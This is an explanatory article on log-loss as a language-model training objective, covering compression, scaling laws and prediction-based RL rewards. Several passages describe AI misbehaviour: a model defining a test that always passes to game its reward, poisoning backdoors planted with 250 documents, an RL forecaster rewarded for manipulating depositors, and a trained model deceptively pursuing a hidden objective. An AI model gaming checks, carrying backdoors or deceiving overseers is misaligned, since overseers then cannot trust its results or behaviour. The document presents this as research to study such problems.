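# Log-loss as a training objective and capability measure for language models

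## What log-loss is and how it relates to compression

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it on existing text, often trillions of words, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to give more probability to the pieces that actually came next. Training minimises log-loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, averaged over the text. Developers also use log-loss to measure a model's quality by computing it on text kept out of training, and this is called held-out loss or validation loss. A model trained only to predict the next piece of text is called a base model. The assistants and agents that the public uses are base models that have been trained further.

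Log-loss comes from information theory, where it is the length of a compressed file. This explains much of its appeal as a score and some of the ways it can be misleading.

### Tokens, nats, bits and bytes

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into them. At each position the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the loss at that position is −log p. For a text of n tokens, whose actual tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

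log-loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats, the unit in which most training software reports loss, and base 2 gives bits; one nat is 1.443 bits. Bits are easier to interpret. If the model gave the next token a probability of 1/2, the loss on that token is one bit. At a probability of 1/4 it is two bits, and at 1% it is 6.6 bits. The loss is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1 and infinite if it gave it a probability of 0, so a model can't safely rule out any token entirely.

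*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports a loss of 2.6 nats per token for a small model, which can be converted to the other usual units. The model's tokenizer split web text into tokens averaging 3.92 bytes (a byte is one plain English character).

| Unit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | | 2.6 |
| Bits per token | 2.6 ÷ 0.693 | 3.75 |
| Perplexity | e^2.6, or 2^3.75 | 13.5 |
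| Bits per byte (BPB) | 3.75 ÷ 3.92 | 0.957 |
| Compressed size as a share of the original | 0.957 ÷ 8 | 12.0% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss in nats. A loss of 2.6 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 13.5, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.5 equally likely tokens. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, because a tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same text into fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. Bits per byte (BPB) corrects for this by dividing the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the original text. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of a contest that scored small models by BPB, gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 entries and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. A loss of 2.6 nats per token would be 1.56 BPB with the smaller vocabulary and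 1.01 with the larger. A per-token loss is therefore of little use for comparing models unless the tokenizer is also given.

### From probabilities to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress a text into a file. It represents the whole text as one interval of numbers between 0 and 1, which it narrows a little for each likely token and a lot for each unlikely one.

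Suppose a vocabulary holds only "the", "cat" and "sat", and the text is "the cat sat". The model first gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, always keeping the tokens in that order, and selects the part for "the", from 0 to 0.5. After "the", the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The coder divides the selected interval in the new proportions and selects the part for "cat", from 0.05 to 0.35. After "the cat", the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the part for "sat" runs from 0.11 to 0.35.

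| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Width | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| sat | 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

What remains is to name the final interval in binary. Each binary digit halves the line: 0 stands for the numbers from 0 to 0.5, 00 for those from 0 to 0.25, and 001 for those from 0.125 to 0.25. That last stretch lies wholly inside the interval from 0.11 to 0.35, so the compressed file is 001, three bits. To decompress it, the receiver runs the same model. The stretch from 0.125 to 0.25 falls in the share of "the", then within that in the share of "cat", then in the share of "sat", and after three tokens the receiver stops. (A real file also carries the text's length or an end marker.)

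The final width, 0.24, is the product of the three probabilities, and naming an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the ideal length is the sum of the per-token losses, here 2.06 bits. The coder needed three bits only because files come in whole bits, and this rounding happens once per file, not once per token. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that practical coders come within a couple of bits of the ideal on long texts. At 3.75 bits per token, a text of a million tokens shrinks to about 469 kilobytes, so the overhead is negligible. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the standard way of training language models has a maximum-compression objective. The equivalence between total log-loss and compressed length is exact except for those few extra bits,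 but it assumes that the receiver already has the model, which can be very large.

### The entropy floor and the honest forecast

No model can bring the loss on fresh text to zero, because people have some freedom in what they write next. Suppose that the source of the text produces each possible token x with true probability p(x), given everything before it, and that the model gives it q(x). The expected loss then splits in two:

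−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum −Σ p log p is the entropy of the source. It doesn't depend on the model and is called the entropy floor. The remaining sum, Σ p log(p/q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, the extra bits the coder uses because its probabilities are wrong. The divergence is never negative. Its negative, in natural logs, is Σ p ln(q/p), and since ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, this sum is at most Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is zero only when q equals p for every token.

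Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Suppose an event has probability 0.7. A forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, which is the entropy. Stating 0.5 gives a loss of exactly 1 bit whatever happens, and stating 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.103 bits. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, but the overconfident one adds 0.222 bits to the expected loss while the underconfident one adds only 0.119, because the logarithm is steep near zero.

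Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 would average 0.58 by stating 0.7, but would average 0.7 by stating 1.0, so forecasters would exaggerate. Accuracy has a different defect, because it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same credit.

The entropy of real text, which sets the floor for log-loss, is hard to establish. Claude Shannon had people guess successive characters of English passages and used their guesses to bound the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, estimated about 1 bit, plus roughly a quarter of a bit for punctuation and capitals, and stressed that nobody can compute the entropy of an actual corpus directly.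 Large models have since gone lower. Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. These figures do not necessarily contradict Shannon's lower bound, because the material differs and, since the Pile has been public for years, part of it may well have been in the training data. The floor applies only on average and only to text the model has not seen; a model can go below it on its training text by memorising. Badger and Neligeorge argue that training past that point makes a model generalise worse.

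### How loss falls with size and data

Developers want to know the loss of a large model before they pay for it. The usual formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The formula thus splits the loss into entropy and divergence again, with the divergence separated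 by cause.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit for the web corpus C4 that amounts to E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353, with loss in nats per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should then reach a loss of 1.87 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 2.56 (the terms are rounded). One with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, should reach 1.87 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 2.02. Training the larger model takes about 4,900 times as much computation and lowers the loss by only 0.54 nats per token. Adding parameters can't make up for a lack of data, because even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would stay at 2.22.

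In both examples the size penalty and the data penalty are almost equal. This follows from minimising L for a fixed amount of training compute, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. The minimum lies where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the penalties are equal when the exponents are equal. For the C4 constants, the minimum is at 19.6 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the near-constant ratio of tokens to parameters to the approximate equality of α and β. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the resulting rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, minimises training loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a smaller one for much longer.

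The formula is still commonly used; *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants. However, it describes runs better than it forecasts them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs that used more compute than the runs it was fitted to, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. E should be interpreted with particular caution because it is the value the curve approaches at infinite model size and infinite data, where nobody has a measurement. It also depends on the corpus and the tokenizer.

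### Compression as a test of intelligence

Because better prediction allows better compression, the size of a compressed file might measure understanding. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, proposed the compression ratio on a standard corpus as a quantitative alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a human by conversation. Suppose a machine could compute the probability P(s) that people would produce any given string s. It could then answer a question q by giving each answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q), and its answers would have exactly the same distribution as a human's. Mahoney argued that people answer questions well but compress text badly because the compressor and decompressor must use identical probabilities, which computers can do and brains cannot.

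The argument concerns a machine that has P exactly. It does not show that when two machines are imperfect, the better compressor is more capable. That is an empirical question, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) later found that compression and average benchmark scores are closely correlated.

In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started a prize based on this idea. The Hutter Prize now rewards anyone who losslessly compresses enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump, to a size at least 1% smaller than the previous record. The winner receives a share of the €500,000 fund equal to the percentage improvement. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists the current record as 110,793,128 bytes (0.886 BPB), which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. Entries must run within about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes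 of memory. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file but offers no prize money.

Both contests add the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. Otherwise an entrant could hide a copy of Wikipedia in the decompressor and submit an empty file. The consequences of this rule for language models came out clearly when Delétang and colleagues attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla and ran it on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The percentages give compressed size relative to the original:

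| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on the whole file | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for speech | | 58.5% | 30.3% | |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008% |

The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech (43.4% and 16.4%), but by either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text beat formats designed for images and audio. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without changing its parameters. The tiny network trained on Wikipedia lacked this ability and doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla's score on Wikipedia is the weakest evidence because Wikipedia was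 in the model's training data.

The last column counts the model as part of the compressed file. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, while the data being compressed is only one gigabyte. Greene found the same pattern with newer models. Qwen3-14B compressed news from 2026 to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. But with its weights included, even the smallest Qwen3 model, at 600 megabytes, would need to compress about 2.88 gigabytes of such text before it beat the ordinary compressor zstd.

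Prequential coding avoids the need to send the trained weights. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network, the sender transmits a piece of text, both train on it in the same way, and they repeat this until the text ends. The file's length is the sum of the losses along the way. In *tufazip*, He (2026) used a variant of this method to compress enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder. The network has 163 million parameters, but only a 4.33-megabyte starting point is sent with the file. The result took second place on Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that by November a dozen compressors could beat it, all of them hybrids of neural networks and other methods. Tufazip also ran on two Nvidia B200 processors for about a week, which is far outside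 the Hutter Prize's limits. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* makes this its main complaint against the contest, arguing that the rule that prevents memorisation also excludes the large models through which AI has advanced.

### Two kinds of gaming

Gaming a score means improving it without improving what people want it to measure. For log-loss, the term covers two largely unrelated problems.

Training pushes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so a model may learn a shortcut that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, where a model earns reward for what it does, researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common. Next-token prediction leaves less room for it because the text is fixed before the model sees it, and because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so a shift away from the true probabilities raises the expected loss.

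The other problem is that people, or AI agents working for them, can exploit a published held-out score. They can train on the test text, tune a program to one known file, or miscount the bytes. The Hutter Prize openly permits tuning, since an entry may fail on any input other than enwik9. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) suspected that recent entries are overfitted to that file and asked whether a better score still means more intelligence. In the BPB contest, Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 entries with implausibly low scores because they suspected that validation text had leaked into them.

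Properness does not protect against this. A model that has memorised the test text assigns a probability near one to every token, and for a text it has already seen, those probabilities are correct. The loss drops towards zero and the compressed file shrinks to almost nothing. The problem can't be detected from the formula, so the safeguard has to come from outside it. One option is to include the decompressor's size in the total, with the drawback just described. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes scoring models on future Wikipedia edits. Greene did something similar on a small scale by choosing news articles and a papal encyclical that appeared a year after the Qwen3 weights were released.

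## Training on log-loss: what a model can and cannot exploit

Log-loss is a safer objective when a model has fewer ways to lower it. In next-token prediction on existing text, essentially the only way is to predict the text better. Four conditions make this true, and reinforcement learning usually breaks several of them.

### Four protective conditions

At every position, the network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For the token that actually comes next, the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score is q − 1, where q is the probability the model gave it. For every other token, the derivative is that token's q. Suppose a context recurs many times and token i follows it a fraction pᵢ of the time. The average derivative for token i is then qᵢ − pᵢ, the model's probability minus the actual frequency. When the two are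 equal for every token, the context contributes no gradient to the parameters on average.

A model trained on log-loss can't change its target, because the text has already been written. Its score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text, so a fluent or flattering prediction earns nothing extra. The model also can't steer towards easier material. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 99% where the text has "Lyon", the training program still feeds it "Lyon" before the next prediction, a practice called teacher forcing. And because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, overstating or understating confidence increases the expected loss compared with giving the true frequencies.

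A model can exploit log-loss if a programming error in the mask that should hide later tokens leaves some of them visible. The model then copies the next token instead of predicting it, and the loss falls towards zero. Developers tend to notice because the loss is impossibly low.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that it writes. The model samples several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If the model chooses among a few kinds of response, the push on kind i is qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where qᵢ is the probability of that kind, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the model's current average reward. Suppose honest attempts at some programming problems succeed 30% of the time and a trick always earns full reward. When the model uses the trick in 1% of its responses, the push towards it is 0.01 × (1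 − 0.307), or 0.007. At 30%, the push is 0.3 × (1 − 0.51), or 0.147, which is 21 times as strong. Once the model produces a trick, the algorithm amplifies it. Log-loss has no such feedback loop, because the model's own samples never enter the calculation.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) documents reward hacking in coding tasks, where programs can check the answers. The reward depended on a function named run_tests(), which the model could define itself. An empty definition that always passes earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. Once the model came across this exploit during training, it used it reliably. Under the programmer prompt that matched training, 49.8% of its responses gave an incorrect solution and defined a test that always passes. The paper's proposed regularisation method suppressed the hacking and kept the accuracy gains without fixing the reward.

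The model could fool the grader here, even though the grader was a program with no preferences, because the grader ran text that the model had written. The target was part of the model's output, and each token the model wrote changed what came after it, including the test. A reward of 0 or 1 also rewards success however the model achieved it, so it gives the model no reason to state honest probabilities.

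Learned rewards have a different weakness. A reward model is a network trained to imitate people's judgements, and the model being trained can exploit its mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by optimising models against small reward models and using a larger one to provide the "true" score. The small model's score kept rising, while the "true" score rose, peaked and then fell. Newer reward models have the same problem. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was trained on scores from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, and drifted into trivial responses that contained no steps. A reward model trained on different labels prevented this, but Qwen then wrote its entire solution as one long step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues,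 2026), a survey, lists language-model judges that favour longer answers and others that reward responses consisting only of punctuation.

### Rewarding better predictions of real text

Developers put up with these problems because reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length before answering, which ordinary next-token training does only weakly. Since 2024, several groups have tried to combine this benefit with the fixed target that real text provides. The model first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and is then rewarded for predicting the next part of a real document. Nobody grades the chain of thought directly.

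Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, took the strictest approach. Their model reasons and then names the next token, and it earns 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already knew how to reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model found easy. The table shows how often the likeliest or final prediction was right on held-out problems, with positions grouped by how uncertain the starting model was:

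| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. This gain is modest for the compute used, because training sampled eight chains of thought, each up to 8,192 tokens long, for every predicted token. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus was almost entirely mathematics.

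Exact matching involves no judge that a model could fool, but it is not a proper scoring rule. If the next token is "the" with probability 0.51 and "a" with probability 0.49, the best policy is to answer "the" every time. A model trained this way learns which token is most likely, but the training does not reward it for learning how likely that token is. The reported scores are accuracies, so they would not show that this information had been lost.

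Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept the logarithm. Their reward for a thought c before the token x is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

The first term of the reward is the log-probability of the real token after the thought. The second is the log-probability of the same token without the thought, computed using a slowly updated average of the model's past parameters. In expectation over real text, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces log-loss. Training changes only the probabilities of the thought tokens.

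Log-loss affects how well a known exploit works. Quiet-STaR, a method from 2024, rewarded thoughts that made the following text more probable, and Dong and colleagues report that models tended to hack this reward by repeating the target token inside the thought. Under log-loss, a thought that merely guesses the token risks a large loss. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, so that giving each a probability of 0.5 yields a loss of 1 bit. If the thought names one of them at random and the model then gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits when the guess is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, or 1.74 on average. Guessing reduces the average loss only where the model is already nearly sure. Under exact matching, the same guess scores no worse on average than any other policy.

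On Qwen3-1.7B, RLP raised the average over a suite of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the ordinarily trained model 39.9%. In a separate comparison, ordinary training with equal compute, and therefore 35 times as much text, scored 38.0% against RLP's 43.4%. The headline result is for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. That gain deserves some suspicion, because the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both versions went through post-training. Most of the early gain was probably something that post-training supplies anyway, such as answering in the expected form. RLP also beat Reinforcement Pre-Training with equal compute, by 42.9% to 35.7%, but that comparison used a base model, whereas Dong and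 colleagues had built their method on a model that could already reason.

RLP's weakness is its baseline, the model's prediction without thinking. The reward rises if thinking improves the prediction, but it also rises if the baseline gets worse. To limit reward hacking, Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the baseline lag behind the model. They argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen baseline, while a baseline with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. This is a sensible compromise, but log-loss on fixed text doesn't need one because it has no baseline.

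Other designs accept predictions that don't match the text word for word, but each relies on a scoring method that the model can exploit. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the next sentence. Few sentences have only one acceptable wording, so another language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original. The first version required the prediction to match the meaning of exactly one sentence, and it worked poorly because the model often ran on into later sentences. The final version accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of the text that follows. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 64.8%, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 21.9% to 27.2%, compared with the same model after a short round of instruction training. The reward needs no human labels, but it depends on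 a judge that the model can exploit, and a short, safe opening counts as much as a substantial prediction. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) avoids a separate judge by comparing the network's hidden states, or internal representations, for the predicted and real continuations. This gives partial credit for near-synonyms. But the representations come from the network being trained, so two continuations can score as similar because the network represents them crudely.

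### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

The same idea works for questions with known answers. A program can take the model's reasoning, append the correct answer in place of the model's own, and read off its probability. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-likelihood of the true answer in this way, because a plain right-or-wrong reward gives so little information. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, ran the most useful comparison, since it separates the effect of the logarithm from everything else. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, a set of competition problems:

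| Training | Correct, taking the likeliest tokens | Correct, sampling | Perplexity of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Log-loss on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward of 1 for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Reward: probability of the true answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Reward: log-probability of the true answer | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

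Rewarding the plain probability is the improper rule from the previous section, which favours exaggeration. In expectation, it is the same as rewarding correct answers. Both produce models that are right about as often as models trained on log-loss when they give their most likely answer, but far more overconfident when they are wrong. The clearest case is Qwen 2.5 3B on a harder problem set, where training on correctness raised its success rate from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsened its perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Models trained on log-loss do worse under sampling because they don't exaggerate their confidence, and a model that keeps 30% of its probability on other answers will give one of them 30% of the time.

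When the reference answers are long, the reward can remove the reasoning it was meant to train. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used written proofs as reference answers, the chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and never recovered. The proofs became easier to predict, but the final perplexity of 3.04 was exactly what ordinary training without reasoning achieved. In the untrained model, shorter chains of thought had been correlated with better predictions, so training favoured shorter ones until almost nothing remained. Penalising short chains kept them long but worsened the results. An earlier group did eventually beat ordinary training on long answers with a related reward, after about ten times as much training, so the collapse may partly reflect stopping too early.

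A reference answer is also only one of many good answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that the reward leaves unspecified anything the reference does not cover. The score measures only how the reasoning affects the prediction, so false or unreadable reasoning earns full reward if it makes the right answer more probable.

In all these methods, the main protection against exploitation is that the target comes from outside the model. A model can easily become more confident in its own output without learning anything, which is harder to do with text someone else wrote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards that lacked an outside target. Rewarding models for being certain of their own answers made performance collapse in every setting under prolonged training, and rewarding agreement with the majority of a model's own answers held up only for models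 already specialised in mathematics.

None of these benchmark gains from training on a prediction reward proves that predicting text taught the model to reason. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which random rewards, or rewards for correct formatting alone, also improved scores in some settings, because training brought out abilities that the base model already had. RLP's comparisons against ordinary training with matched data and compute partly address this concern, but they don't include a random reward.

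### Learning what is wrong in the text

Log-loss is robust in the sense that a model can't lower it without predicting better, but whether better prediction is desirable depends on the text. If 30% of the passages that raise some medical question give the wrong answer, a model that can't tell these passages from the others minimizes its loss by giving the wrong answer a probability of 30%. Correcting the error would raise its loss. A more capable model can lower its loss further by learning which kinds of page contain the error, and it will then reproduce the error more often on those pages.

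Attackers can exploit this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker would need. Each poisoned document began with text from an ordinary document, followed by a made-up tag and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the tag appeared. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in.

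With 100 documents the attack was unreliable. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack. A fixed number is far easier to supply, since anyone can publish 250 web pages. The experiments tested a harmless behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They do not show whether the number stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviours.

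The objective worked as it should in these runs. Random tokens did follow the tag in the training text, so a model that learned this pattern predicted the text better. It is also almost impossible to detect this learning from the loss. The 250 documents held about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Even if learning the pattern reduced the loss by 10 nats on every poisoned token, the average training loss would fall by only 0.000016 nats. On held-out text without the tag, there is no reason to expect any change.

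### Falsehoods from true text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model will state falsehoods even if every sentence it trained on was true, because it fits the text well. Suppose the training text never mentions an obscure person's birthday. The best forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365, but a sentence sampled from that forecast will confidently give a specific date that is almost certainly wrong.

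The general argument compares writing with a quiz. Let V be the set of true statements and E the much larger set of plausible false ones. Half the quiz items are drawn from the training distribution and half at random from E, and the task is to tell which are true. The model can serve as a quiz-taker: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and reject it otherwise. The share of falsehoods in the model's own writing then satisfies

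falsehoods ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The quiz-taker can fail in two ways, and each implies that the model writes falsehoods. If the quiz-taker accepts a share s of the false statements, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with probability at least s. If the quiz-taker rejects true statements, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability they should have had must be either on false statements that the quiz-taker also rejects or on statements it accepts. The quantity δ limits the second possibility, because it is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual frequency in the text.

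The gap δ connects the bound to log-loss. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor and rescale the rest to match. The gap equals the rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1. A model with a large δ could lower its loss by this simple adjustment, so a well-trained model should have a small δ, which makes the bound informative. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the number that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many the model has effectively not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

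The theorem allows for programs that never state falsehoods, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or a lookup table that declines every question outside its list. Such programs would predict human text badly, however, because people writing about birthdays mostly give dates. The argument is therefore specifically about models with low loss. Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain after post-training to benchmarks that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong guess.

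### When a model's output returns as text

The training text is fixed within a run, but later runs may include text written by earlier models, because people publish model output and developers then collect it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on the output of its previous version. Rare content disappeared, and perplexity on the original human text rose. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round considerably reduced the effect.

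A rough calculation shows why the mixture of human and model-written text matters. Suppose each round of training adds an error e, because the data and the model are finite, and a share λ of the next round's text comes from the current model. If errors simply add up, the total after each round is λ times the old total plus e, and it settles at e/(1 − λ). With half the text from the model, the total is 2e, and with nine tenths it is 10e. With no human text, it grows without limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that the error stays bounded when new text accumulates alongside the old instead of replacing it. A reasonably careful developer can therefore avoid total collapse. A subtler problem is that machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text, so the training loss can fall while the model drifts away from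 the writing it was supposed to learn.

Forecasts that influence events break the fixed-target condition more directly. Suppose an agency publishes a probability q that a bank will fail. Worried depositors react, and the actual probability of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability that results from it, and its expected loss is 0.971 bits. If the agency publishes 0.18 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.29 and the expected loss is 0.921 bits. The misleading forecast scores better because it calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Its loss is close to the lowest the agency can achieve, yet it understates the risk by 11 percentage points.

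*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast is a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. Under any proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For events with two outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules can be constructed whose best forecasts are arbitrarily close to a fixed point. The paper proves that no scoring rule can do this for more than two outcomes, which is discouraging for language models because their vocabularies have many thousands of entries.

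The training method strongly affects which forecast the model learns to give. Suppose a developer trains a model on past bank failures with log-loss, publishes its forecasts, and retrains on the new outcomes. If the first forecast is 0.18, the observed frequency is 0.29. The retrained model then forecasts 0.29, which leads to a frequency of 0.345. The next round leads to 0.3725, and further rounds approach 0.4. Each round treats past outcomes as given, so retraining ends at the honest fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a point performatively stable. Suppose instead that the developer uses reinforcement learning and rewards the model with the log score of each published forecast. The algorithm tries different forecasts and favours those that score higher, which leads to 0.18. Both methods use the same scoring formula, but the second rewards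 the model for manipulating depositors.

Retraining does not guarantee a good outcome. If alarm alone can make a bank fail, there may be two self-consistent forecasts of the probability of failure, one near 0 and one near 1. Both would be accurate and have low loss, but a developer who starts from a pessimistic forecast may end at the one in which the bank fails.

### Low loss and a model's aims

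Log-loss is very hard to cheat. AI safety researchers disagree about how strongly this suggests that a model with low loss has no goal other than prediction.

Sceptics point out that loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, and different internal processes can output the same ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training might produce a network that pursues an objective of its own. If the network understood that it was in training, it could score well for as long as that served its objective and behave differently later. Its loss on the training text would be the same as a harmless network's.

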